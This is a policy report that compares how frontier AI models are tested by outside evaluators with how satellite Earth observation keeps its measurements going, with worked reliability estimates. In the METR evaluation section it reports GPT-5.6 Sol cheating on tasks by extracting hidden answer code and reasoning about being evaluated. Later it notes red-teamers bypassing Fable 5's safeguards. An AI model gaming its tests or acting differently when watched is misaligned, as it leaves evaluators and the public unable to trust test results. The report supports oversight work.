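# Avoiding single points of failure in the infrastructure for evaluating frontier AI

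## How frontier AI is tested, and why satellite observation is a useful comparison

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies that develop these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test each new one before release and often let a few outsiders test it too. These structured tests, called evaluations, cover what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Without outside testing, everyone else would have to rely on the developer's claims about its own product.

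A few government institutes, non-profits and contractors do most of the testing of frontier AI. If one of them withdraws, runs out of money or is ordered to stop, the public may no longer learn what a new model can do. The agencies that observe the Earth from orbit have faced a similar problem since the 1970s. Satellites have failed, governments have cancelled the agencies' budgets, and archives that scientists relied on have closed. The agencies' successes and failures in keeping their measurements going are useful to anyone trying to do the same for AI, provided they account for the differences between the two fields.

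### One evaluation from start to finish

In June 2026, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model (METR, 2026). The evaluation is a useful example because METR reported what it received, what went wrong and who had to approve the text.

OpenAI first gave METR access to the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. Both came through an API, an interface that lets outsiders send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. METR could also read Sol's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI provided a setup guide for outside assessors, along with updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

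METR then ran Sol on its own suite of software tasks. The tasks vary in length, measured by how long a skilled person would need to complete them. METR uses the model's successes and failures to estimate its "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Scoring was the hard part because Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range that the tasks can reliably measure. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and left no data for several of the informative long tasks. METR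 considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of the level at which OpenAI's safety policy treats a model's capacity for AI research as critical. It based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

Before METR could publish its findings, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Under an informal understanding, they checked only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers that the work "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". METR's earlier industry-wide study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), did not need the participating companies' approval.

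Results can take other routes. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published the scores, the number of attempts and the computing budget on its own website, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI published AISI's findings on a later model in its own safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Some results never reach the public. An American executive order of June 2026 set up classified testing of models' hacking abilities. Under the order, the government asks participating developers to give it their strongest models for up to 30 days before selected partners get them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

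### What an evaluation needs

METR's evaluation of Sol depended on OpenAI's permission, METR's tasks, its researchers and computers, its funding, and its website. If any one of these had been missing, the public would have learned nothing from METR about Sol. Every evaluation has the same five needs: access to the model; tests and tools; staff and computing power; money and a mandate; and a place to keep and publish the results.

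Testers get varying degrees of access to models. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that some now get days with a model where they used to get weeks, and that they often share one connection with a usage cap. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. The UK institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled from published statements with some help from an AI model. Apollo Research, a London company that tests models for deception, also looked at Opus 4.6 but decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

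Tests become too easy as models improve. The UK institute started in 2023 with chat-based questioning, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag", and later to whole simulated networks. Replacements can be expensive. The head of EquiStamp, a testing contractor, told Axios that to make a harder version of one popular cybersecurity test, he would have to buy unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 or $100,000 each.

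A model's score depends partly on how much computing power the evaluator uses. One of the UK institute's simulated attacks has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a corporate network, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Its performance was still improving at that limit, so an evaluator who could use only a tenth as many tokens would probably have reported weaker performance.

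A mandate is the authority to carry out evaluations and report on them. A government body gets one from a minister or a statute, while a non-profit has to assemble one from its agreements with developers. Somebody must also keep the questions, transcripts and scores, or nobody can check a result once the model is no longer available.

### Who supplies these things in late 2026

- Developers decide who may use their unreleased models. They also run many tests themselves and publish results, their own and other people's, in the documents that accompany a release.
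- The US centre is the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. NIST, the national standards institute, is its parent.
- The UK institute has access agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and has tested more than 30 models, according to a commentary from CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute. It gives away its testing software, Inspect. It cannot compel a company to do anything.
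- The EU AI Office has legal powers under the EU's AI Act and buys in much of its technical help, through a €9.08 million tender described in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The contractors are to build tools that stay private to the European Commission.
- Non-profits such as METR rely partly on donors. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the release of its testing platform, Hawk, which at least one government unit uses.
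- Contractors write tests and run them. Scale AI built a 600-question chemistry test with the US centre, as reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). SecureBio (2026) announced a contract for biological tests with the EU AI Office after an earlier one with the US centre, and OpenAI used 322 of SecureBio's virology questions on GPT-6 Astra.

### Single points of failure and gaps

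A single point of failure is a part whose loss alone stops the whole system from working. A gap is a period in which nobody independent of the developer can make and report a needed measurement. For example, if one laboratory outside the AI companies has the only good test of whether a model can help a novice make a nerve agent, that laboratory is a single point of failure. If its grant runs out in March and a successor doesn't have a test ready until September, the six months in between are a gap. During that time, no outsider can tell the public whether newly released models can give a novice this help.

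The words "or make known" matter because an evaluator told to stop publishing may go on testing, but outsiders learn nothing from it. In June 2026 officials told the US centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the new executive order took effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre seems to have stopped publishing only its assessments of American models, since its news list at NIST shows draft guidance and assessments of Chinese models after June. An Associated Press report in November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), was therefore too broad in saying that the centre had stopped publishing its research. METR and the UK institute still had findings on American models in print that summer and autumn, so the public lost only the findings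 that the US centre alone could produce.

### How Earth observation works

An Earth observation system has four parts. A satellite carries instruments that record light, heat or radar echoes from the ground. It radios the readings to a ground station, a site with a large dish antenna. An archive stores the readings, with corrections for known errors, and distributes copies. Users turn these into crop forecasts, maps of burnt forest or records of retreating glaciers. If the chain breaks at any point, users get nothing, even if the satellite is working.

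Landsat is the American programme that has imaged the world's land since 1972. NASA builds and launches its satellites, and the US Geological Survey operates them and keeps the archive. Taxpayers fund both agencies through budgets that Congress has to renew. European governments pay for the comparable Sentinel satellites through the EU and the European Space Agency. Private firms such as Planet also sell images, and governments are among their main customers. Landsat's users now pay nothing. The programme charged them for decades but had opened its entire archive for free download by February 2009, according to NASA's *Open Data*.

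### Where the comparison holds

Satellite observation and AI testing are both expensive. A Landsat satellite costs hundreds of millions of dollars. AI testing is far cheaper (the US centre gets $10 million a year), but the cost of computing and specialists is rising. Sharing an existing image or test score with one more person costs almost nothing, and most of the people who benefit never pay. A farmer gains from a drought map, and a hospital gains from a warning that new models can break into poorly defended networks, even if neither has heard of the body that made the measurement.

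This makes it hard to leave the work to the market. *Landsat's History*, by Williams, Goward and colleagues, argues that attempts to privatise Landsat dramatically harmed the collection, availability and use of its data, and that only the joint efforts of civilian and defence organisations saved the programme from termination. Its writers were close to Landsat and could be expected to value it highly, but the programme did depend on a very small number of offices, which for long stretches decided whether the record continued. AI evaluation today depends on a few organisations in much the same way.

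Satellite observation and AI testing are most alike in the value of an unbroken series of measurements. Forty years of images from instruments calibrated to one another can show that a forest is shrinking, which a single image cannot do. Test scores also need earlier results for comparison. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at the UK institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. That figure means little without the fact that no model could complete any such task before April 2025, which the institute knows only because it had been testing models all along.

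The comparison is imperfect even here. An evaluator who misses a test can sometimes run it later, if the developer has kept the model and is willing to give access, whereas nobody can now photograph a forest as it was in 1985. But by the time the test is run, the model may have been in public use for months.

### Where it breaks down

A state can observe the Earth by satellite without permission from the countries it passes over, and a private operator needs a licence only from its own government. A frontier model, however, is private property. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that access to non-public information usually rests on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially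 influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. A second satellite gives an independent view of the same field, but a second evaluator may rely on the same company for access as the first, and that company can withdraw access from both.

Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish them for anyone to download and run. The UK institute and the US centre jointly tested one such Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, in the days between its launch and the planned release of its weights. Once a model's weights are public, any competent laboratory can repeat the tests without asking permission. The satellite comparison fits these models rather well, but the most capable American models are not open-weight.

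Publication also affects satellite data and AI tests differently. A satellite image stays useful however many people see it, so the satellite agencies could make their data both safer and more useful by distributing copies. A published test can end up in the material on which companies train their next models, and a good score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. Evaluators call this contamination. Scale AI held back the data for its chemistry test for this reason; its head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. The UK institute could not rule out contamination in one of its own results on GPT-6 Astra, a jump in the difficulty of the mathematics that the model could do without written reasoning. Scores can be published without losing their value, though publishing the details of a successful attack can be dangerous.

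A glacier melts at the same rate whether or not a satellite is overhead, but an AI model can respond to being tested. Sol attacked the tests, and METR saw it reason about the evaluation environment, which leaves some doubt about whether a model behaves the same way under test as it does elsewhere.

Frontier AI also changes faster than satellite programmes do. NASA launched Landsat 7 in 1999, and it returned images for more than two decades. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, added two more GPT-6 models to the same safety document by 22 September, and added a line of always-on agents built on Astra a week later. A satellite programme that loses six months of images may miss a growing season, while a six-month gap in outside testing from April 2026 would have covered the launches of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

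## Finding the weak points and estimating the chance of a gap

The number of evaluators is a poor guide to how easily outside testing could stop. Five evaluators that all need one company's permission can lose it together, so they may be easier to disrupt than two with little in common. Reliability engineers handle this problem by starting from the failure they want to avoid and working back to the losses that would cause it. The method suits AI evaluation well, where it produces a list of weak points and, with a good deal of guesswork, an estimate of the chance of a gap in outside testing.

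### Working back from a question

The search for weak points starts with a specific question that somebody must always be able to answer, such as "Does this new model give real help with a cyberattack?" "Does anyone test frontier AI?" is too vague to work with. The question also needs a deadline and an audience. In this example, the public should have an answer from someone other than the developer by the day of release. A test of the public version a month later is weaker as well as late. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a released model's guardrails can hide what it can do, and that usage caps can leave an evaluator with too few runs for reliable statistics.

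The next step is to list what the answer needs, starting with the five needs of every evaluation, which include access to the model and a place to publish. Each entry should state a minimum, because an evaluator can lose part of what it needs and still carry on, but do the work badly. For access, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator send requests and read the replies, grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access opens up the whole model and lets the evaluator retrain it. Black-box access may be enough for the cyberattack question if the developer also supplies a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Without that version, failed attacks might show only that the safeguards were on.

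The next step is to find the losses that would prevent the answer. A cut set is a group of parts whose joint loss would do this. It is minimal if restoring any one part would bring the answer back. A minimal cut set with one part is a single point of failure.

Suppose two evaluators, A and B, each need the developer's permission as well as their own tests, staff, money and freedom to publish. The developer's permission is a single point of failure, because losing it stops both evaluators. Otherwise, stopping both takes two losses, one from A's four parts and one from B's, which makes sixteen minimal pairs. If A and B use the same tests, the tests become another single point of failure and only nine pairs remain. This system is weaker even though fewer combinations of losses would stop it, so the size of the smallest combinations matters more than the number of combinations.

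A single point of failure can be far from the part that everyone is watching. In October 2011, Suomi NPP joined the civilian weather satellites that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs for the United States. Soon after the launch, the data links between a receiver in Svalbard, Norway, and the United States were severed. The satellite was working, but its data could not reach the United States until NOAA set up a temporary backup, according to *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2012), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office.

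### One question in late 2026

Roughly three outside sources could tell the public whether an American company's newly released closed model can break into a defended corporate network: the UK institute, the US centre, and private evaluators, both contractors and non-profits. The EU AI Office might become a fourth, although the tools it has ordered are to stay private.

| What goes missing | Separate losses | Why the public gets no answer |
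|---|---|---|
| The developer's permission to test before release | 1 | All three routes start with it |
| Enough capacity on the developer's test connection | 1 | Testers often share one capped connection |
| Any one of the UK institute's own needs (money, staff, test networks, freedom to publish), plus private evaluators' freedom to publish | 2 | The US centre has already stopped publishing its assessments of American models |

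These entries are judgements based on public arrangements. The contracts that would settle some of them are mostly secret, as Brundage and colleagues observed, so anyone compiling the table seriously would have to ask the evaluators for those contracts. A separate connection for the UK institute, for instance, would remove the second row.

The last row used to have three members, including the US centre's freedom to publish. Officials told the centre to pause its public reports in June 2026, so only the other two members would now have to be lost to cause a gap. Each loss shortens every set it belonged to, so the table needs redrawing after each one, even if the public noticed no difference at the time.

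Satellite planners use a similar test. In 2013 an independent review team told NOAA that a programme is robust if it would take two failures to cause a gap and if the programme can be restored to that position after one failure. A fragile programme is "one spacecraft away from catastrophe". The Congressional Research Service's *Minding the Data Gap*, which reports these definitions, adds that NOAA later set a one-year deadline for that restoration. By this standard the cyberattack question is fragile, because a single refusal by the developer would leave it unanswered. No one seems to have a deadline for replacing the US centre's missing reports either.

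### Why another evaluator may add little

Suppose each evaluator has a probability q of losing access in a given year, and the losses are independent. The chance that all n evaluators lose access that year is then qⁿ. With q = 0.2 and three evaluators, this is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. These inputs are illustrative because the history of outside access to frontier models is too short to estimate real ones.

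The result changes a great deal if the evaluators share a cause of failure. Let half of each one's 20% risk come from a single event that would stop them all, such as a developer ending its outside testing programme, and give that event a probability c = 0.1. If the event does not happen, each evaluator can still fail for reasons of its own, with probability q′. To keep the total at 20%, q′ must satisfy c + (1 − c)q′ = 0.2, which gives q′ = 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. The chance that all three fail is now

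c + (1 − c)q′³ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101,

or about 10.1%. Each evaluator is exactly as reliable as before, but the chance of losing all three has risen more than twelvefold.

| Evaluators | All fail, separate causes only | All fail, half of each one's risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.01% |

A fourth evaluator of the same kind lowers the risk that all fail by only about a tenth of a percentage point, and it adds another place from which a developer's secrets could leak. Adding more such evaluators can never bring the risk below 10%, because the shared event alone accounts for that much. Halving the chance of the shared event would cut the risk for three evaluators to about 5.1%. Replacing the third evaluator with one that the event cannot affect would cut it to about 2.2%, even if the replacement is no more reliable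 than the others. The two exposed evaluators both fail with probability 11.1% and the replacement fails independently with probability 20%, so the probability that all three fail is 0.111 × 0.2.

The formulas treat an evaluator that loses access as lost for the whole year. If access usually comes back within a month, separate losses will rarely overlap, and qⁿ overestimates the chance of a gap. Allowing for recovery lowers the estimate much less when a shared cause is involved, because all the evaluators lose access on the same day, however long the loss lasts.

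Evaluators that look independent may share a cause of failure that is hard to spot. American weather satellites had such a shared cause, and it came from an attempt to save money. For decades NOAA and the Defense Department ran separate polar satellites. In May 1994 a presidential directive told them to merge the two programmes to reduce duplication. By 2010 the estimated cost had more than doubled, to about $15 billion, launches had slipped by over five years, and the White House had announced that it was breaking up the merged programme. The two agencies began separate replacements, but the Defense Department cancelled its own in early 2012. Meanwhile NOAA, short of money, had told its European partners that it could no longer supply sensors for their next series of satellites. In 2012 GAO found that all three orbits on which American forecasters relied were at risk, even though NOAA, the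 Defense Department and the Europeans each covered a different one.

The complaints that AI evaluators have in common may share a cause. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows, limited connections and expensive tests all felt "downstream" of companies granting access voluntarily. If he is right, a risk table that lists these as three separate problems will make the system look safer than it is. A very strong model could also be a shared cause of failure. Many frontier models already score highly on routine hacking tests, according to Axios, so one big advance could make several evaluators' tests too easy to be informative, even if each evaluator had written its own.

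### Counting a gap in model releases

The estimate depends on both the chance of a gap and how long the gap would last. For frontier AI, the natural way to measure that length is the number of major models released without an independent evaluation. A simple estimate multiplies the yearly chance of a gap by its length in months and by the number of major releases per month.

At the mid-2026 pace of releases, three major models from OpenAI and Anthropic alone would go unevaluated during a six-month gap. With the 10.1% chance from the shared-cause example, that averages about 0.3 missed releases a year, or roughly one every three years. With separate causes only, the average is about one every forty years.

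This average doesn't account for timing, which matters because testing before release happens in short bursts. A one-week outage could have prevented the UK institute's three-day evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6, while a month-long outage between releases might not disrupt any testing. Records of lost access should therefore include which releases each loss affected as well as how long it lasted.

A gap ends when a replacement evaluator produces results that people can use, which may be long after it has signed an agreement and hired staff. Weather agencies likewise learned to count a gap as lasting until a new satellite's data are usable. Forecasters began using one of Suomi NPP's main instruments seven months after launch, but NOAA needed more than two years to fully validate the satellite's most important data products, according to GAO's *Polar Weather Satellites* (2014).

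### The satellite gap that never came

NOAA and its auditors spent six years arguing over the chance of a gap in the afternoon orbit. Polar satellites pass over the whole Earth twice a day, and NOAA says they supply 80% of the data used in the American computer models for forecasts of three days or more. Engineers had built Suomi NPP mainly to test instruments for the merged programme. When that programme collapsed, NOAA had to use Suomi NPP as a working weather satellite, with no successor due until March 2017.

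GAO warned in June 2012 of a gap in satellite data of 17 to 53 months. The lower figure assumed that Suomi NPP would last its expected five years, to October 2016, and that its successor, JPSS-1, would launch on time and then need a year of checks. NASA managers had doubts about the workmanship of some sensors, so a worse case assumed that Suomi NPP would last only three years, which would make the gap 41 months. According to SpaceNews, the 53-month case added a one-year launch delay. GAO called a gap "almost certain", and NOAA thought 18 to 24 months most likely.

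The warning became famous the following February, when GAO put the satellites on its High-Risk List of the federal programmes that most need attention. Nextgov's *GAO renews satellite warning* (2013) reported that Gene Dodaro, the head of GAO, told a congressional committee the gap could last up to 53 months, repeating the range from the previous June.

By October 2013 NOAA had cut its estimate of the gap to three months. Suomi NPP was performing well, so the agency extended its expected life, dropped earlier assumptions about seals and bearings wearing out, and shortened the time allowed for checking its successor. GAO doubted the new estimate because NOAA's dates did not match its launch commitment, which alone implied a gap of at least six months, and because NOAA's analysis left out space debris too small to track. An early assessment of JPSS-1 put the chance of debris disabling its fuel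 tanks over the mission at 29% without shielding and as little as 0.5% with it. Suomi NPP had no shielding. GAO offered new scenarios, including one in which JPSS-1 failed at launch and forecasters had to wait for the next satellite.

| Estimate | Suomi NPP stops | A successor is ready | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2012 | October 2016 | March 2018 | 17 months |
| GAO, 2012 | October 2014 | March 2018 | 41 months |
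| GAO, 2012, launch a year late | October 2014 | March 2019 | 53 months |
| GAO, 2014 | October 2016 | September 2017 | 11 months |
| GAO, 2014, debris strike | December 2014 | September 2017 | 33 months |
| GAO, 2014, launch failure | October 2016 | June 2022 | 5 years 8 months |
| What happened | Still working in 2018 | May 2018 | None |

In April 2015 NOAA added up to four years to the Suomi NPP satellite's expected life and no longer forecast a gap in satellite data. GAO objected that NOAA's chart now showed the satellite working until late 2020, although NOAA's own reliability analysis gave only a 50% chance that it would still be fully functioning then. At a hearing that December, NOAA said Suomi NPP had a more than 80% chance of lasting until its successor was in place. The Congressional Research Service noted that estimates of the gap at that point ranged from zero to seven years.

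JPSS-1 launched in November 2017, eight months late, and NOAA declared it fully operational on 30 May 2018, while the older satellite was still working, as SpaceNews reported. GAO removed weather satellite gaps from its high-risk list the next year (*High-Risk Series*, 2019).

The auditors' timetable for the successor was nearly right. They had expected its data no earlier than March 2018, and forecasters got the finished service that May. If Suomi NPP had stopped working in October 2016, the gap would have been 19 months. Almost all of the error was in the estimate of how long the old satellite would last. NOAA and GAO had both started by treating its five-year design life, the period for which its builders meant it to work, as a forecast, but satellites often last much longer than their design life.

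The warning may have been justified even though no gap occurred. A single outcome cannot show whether the chance of a gap was 20% or 80%, and the warning may have helped to prevent one. After GAO's criticism, NOAA drew up a list of 35 measures, and by early 2016 it had finished 16 of them, including a procedure to prolong the life of a key instrument part on Suomi NPP and manoeuvres to avoid debris. Nobody knows how much these measures helped. Still, "almost certain" was too strong for a conclusion that depended heavily on one uncertain lifetime.

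The end date of an AI evaluator's grant or access agreement is also not a reliable forecast, because the funder may renew the grant or the developer may walk away early. A useful estimate gives the end date and the chance of renewal separately, and both are updated every year. NOAA's public *LEO Flyout Chart* (2026) does something similar for satellites, marking the periods in which a satellite's risk of a mission-ending failure reaches 11–20%, 21–30% and 31–40%. A similar chart for the main evaluators would fit on one page.

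The estimate should also prompt action once it reaches an agreed level. GAO's *Polar Weather Satellites* (2013) criticised NOAA's first plan for a gap because it lacked triggers, or conditions for starting its countermeasures. Even the 2015 version set no target for how quickly key data had to return. For the cyberattack question, a funder might agree to start paying for a second set of test networks if the chance that the UK institute will lose its own within a year reaches 30%.

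The extra satellites reduced NOAA's dependence on Suomi NPP. After the agency launched another in 2022, Suomi NPP became the second backup. When a cosmic-ray hit or something similar disabled its infrared sounder in December 2025, engineers tried to revive the instrument but gave up, partly because no requirement depended on it any longer, according to NOAA's *S-NPP CrIS End of Operational Use* (2026). In August 2026 the agency announced that all data from the satellite would end that November, fifteen years after launch.

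### Removing data to see what it was worth

Weather forecasters can measure how much a gap in data would hurt by running a data-denial experiment. They rerun an old forecast without some of the observations and compare it with the original. The US National Weather Service did this for the major snowstorm that hit the Mid-Atlantic coast in February 2010. GAO reported that without data from the afternoon orbit, the models put the storm too far east and predicted about half of the precipitation three to five days ahead, underestimating the snow by at least 10 inches.

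The best-known case is Hurricane Sandy, which turned sharply west in October 2012 and struck New Jersey. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had accurately predicted the landfall five days ahead. In *The Role of Satellite Data in the Forecasting of Hurricane Sandy*, McNally, Bonavita and Thépaut (2013) reran ECMWF's system without any data from polar satellites, which made up about 90% of the observations it used. They withheld the data from 20 October onwards, five days before the start of the key forecast, so that the system's estimate of the atmosphere had time to drift.

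The new forecast stayed close to the original for the first four days. On the fifth it went wrong, keeping the storm out in the Atlantic and later bringing it ashore in Maine, some 800 km too far north. The researchers traced the error to the North Pacific, where the system had made a depression slightly too weak. The error grew as it travelled east and changed the winds that steered the hurricane. A forecast started a day later also failed, and the system didn't get it right without polar data until it started from three days before landfall. Removing data from the satellites that hover over the equator caused only a slight error in timing.

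McNally and colleagues then removed the main types of polar data one at a time: the microwave and infrared readings, the measurements that use GPS signals, and the ocean winds. Each time, the five-day forecast still predicted that Sandy would hit New Jersey at the right time. No single type of data was a single point of failure, but all of them together formed a cut set, because the forecast failed without them.

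A forecasting system combines new observations with its own previous forecast, weighting each by its estimated reliability. In the first experiment, these weights still assumed a full set of satellites. The researchers then recalculated them for the reduced set, which gave the previous forecast less weight and the remaining observations more. The five-day forecast recovered almost all of its lost accuracy, but the four-day forecast improved only marginally, and forecasts for six or more days ahead did not improve at all.

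McNally and colleagues had limited their conclusions to one storm and one forecasting system, but GAO used the study less carefully. Dodaro cited it in support of the warning about the afternoon orbit, but the experiment had removed the polar satellites in every orbit, including European ones that were in no immediate danger. GAO later presented the finding as one about NOAA's own forecasts, although the published experiment tested only the European system. Ryan Maue, a meteorologist at a private forecasting firm, told Climate Central that a fair test would need months of varied weather, and that the main American model had missed Sandy's path five days out even with all the satellite data. The snowstorm test was more relevant because it removed only the data that the country stood to lose, but it also covered just one storm.

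### A denial experiment for AI

The equivalent for AI is to remove one evaluator's results and see whether the decision to release a model changes. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Charnock and colleagues write that companies increasingly rely on outside evaluations to judge whether a model is safe to deploy, and this test would be one way to check whether release decisions depend on them.

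A company could begin with a model it has already released and collect the evidence its decision-makers had at the time. One panel, familiar with the company's safety policy but not involved in the release, would get the full file. Other panels would get the same file with some evidence removed, such as the UK institute's hacking results. Each panel would decide whether to release the model, release it with tighter safeguards or hold it back, and would record its confidence. Recording confidence is important because companies release most of the models they take this far, so removing evidence may never change the decision itself.

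The Sandy experiments suggest how to do this well. The panels should lose groups of results as well as single ones. If three evaluators have each found the same dangerous ability, removing any one of them will change nothing, and a careless reader could conclude that none of the three is needed. Some panels should also be able to respond to the loss, for instance by asking the remaining evaluators for more tests, as a real company might. One release is not enough for deciding whom to fund, so it would be better to use a dozen or more of different kinds.

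Removing evidence from a past case is harder to interpret for evaluators than for forecasters, who can drop a satellite reading from an old forecast without changing the hurricane. If an evaluator finds a hole in a model's safeguards, the developer may fix it before release, and deleting the evaluator's report afterwards doesn't undo the fix. A shadow panel could avoid some of this problem by working alongside the real decision-makers before release, with part of the evidence withheld from the panel while the people responsible for the decision see everything.

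The experiment could also show that outside results don't affect the company's decision. They would still be useful, because the public, governments and hospitals also use them. It would be worth asking a second set of panels, drawn from these groups, what precautions they would take with and without each evaluator's findings.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what a search for weak points might find. Its conclusion might well hold without METR's own time-horizon figures, since it rested on the long-term trend and OpenAI's test scores. Without those scores, only the trend would be left. This suggests that OpenAI was the hardest source to replace, even though the evaluation was meant to be independent of it.

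## Securing more than one route to the models

Every outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a closed model. Events in 2026 showed that some also need the US government's permission. In June the government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and in September it reportedly asked two developers to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had tested them. A second route to a model is useful only if it gives evaluators enough access and the people who closed the main route can't close it too.

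### What each kind of access reveals

Anyone with an account can test a model through its public interface. This shows how the finished product behaves with its safeguards on. But the developer can close the account at any time, and tests for dangerous abilities look a lot like misuse.

A pre-release interface gives an evaluator a similar view while the developer can still fix or delay the model. A few days may be enough to find holes in the safeguards. On 9 June 2026 Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's red team (the staff who attack a system to find its flaws), wrote that he and a colleague had needed only a few hours with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to get harmful answers to single questions. After two more days they could sometimes get it to take several harmful steps in a row, according to The Stack. Measuring the full extent of a model's abilities takes longer. Charnock and colleagues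 write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to build new tests or rerun failed ones. But if evaluators start much earlier, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one they tested.

Testing a model without safeguards shows what somebody could do with it after getting round its protections. Removing the model's own refusals may not be enough, because developers also add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. As a trusted partner, AISI can switch off developers' cyber classifiers during its tests, which ordinary customers cannot do.

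Access to a model's internals can reveal behaviour that questions and answers miss. An evaluator who can see the probability of each possible next word can estimate the chance of a rare dangerous answer more accurately than by collecting answers one at a time. Training the model further on the evaluator's own data can bring out hidden abilities, and evaluators can also search the network's internal activity for signs of dishonesty. An interface can pass on these readings while the model stays on the developer's computers, but developers still worry that evaluators could use them to work out trade secrets.

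Staff placed inside the company can check things they could not learn from any copy of the model, such as whether anyone responds when an internal monitor raises an alarm.

A developer can end any of these arrangements by revoking a key, letting an agreement lapse or asking visitors to leave. A government can end them by ordering the developer to do so, and the order may affect evaluators with identical agreements differently if their staff have different nationalities.

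### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute and several private testers had helped to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

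At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access to it, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company switched both models off for every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its older models remained available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter to the press.

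According to Anthropic, the government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In Axios' *Scoop*, an unnamed official adds that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and says the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a broader fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would misuse such models.

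Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing special. It later tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and says that all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, so an outside check would have been valuable. The government's worry was still reasonable. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Davies had just shown that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that when companies describe their products as munitions, "eventually a government takes you at your word". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also reports that critics saw the order as a punishment, because the Pentagon had been in a public fight with Anthropic since February.

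The legal theory behind the order matters more to evaluators than the dispute over the bypass. The letter treated remote use of a model on American servers as an export. If that theory stands, every prompt a British tester sends to an American model may need a licence. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had taken the opposite view of remote software in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power to treat remote use as an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada was already suing.

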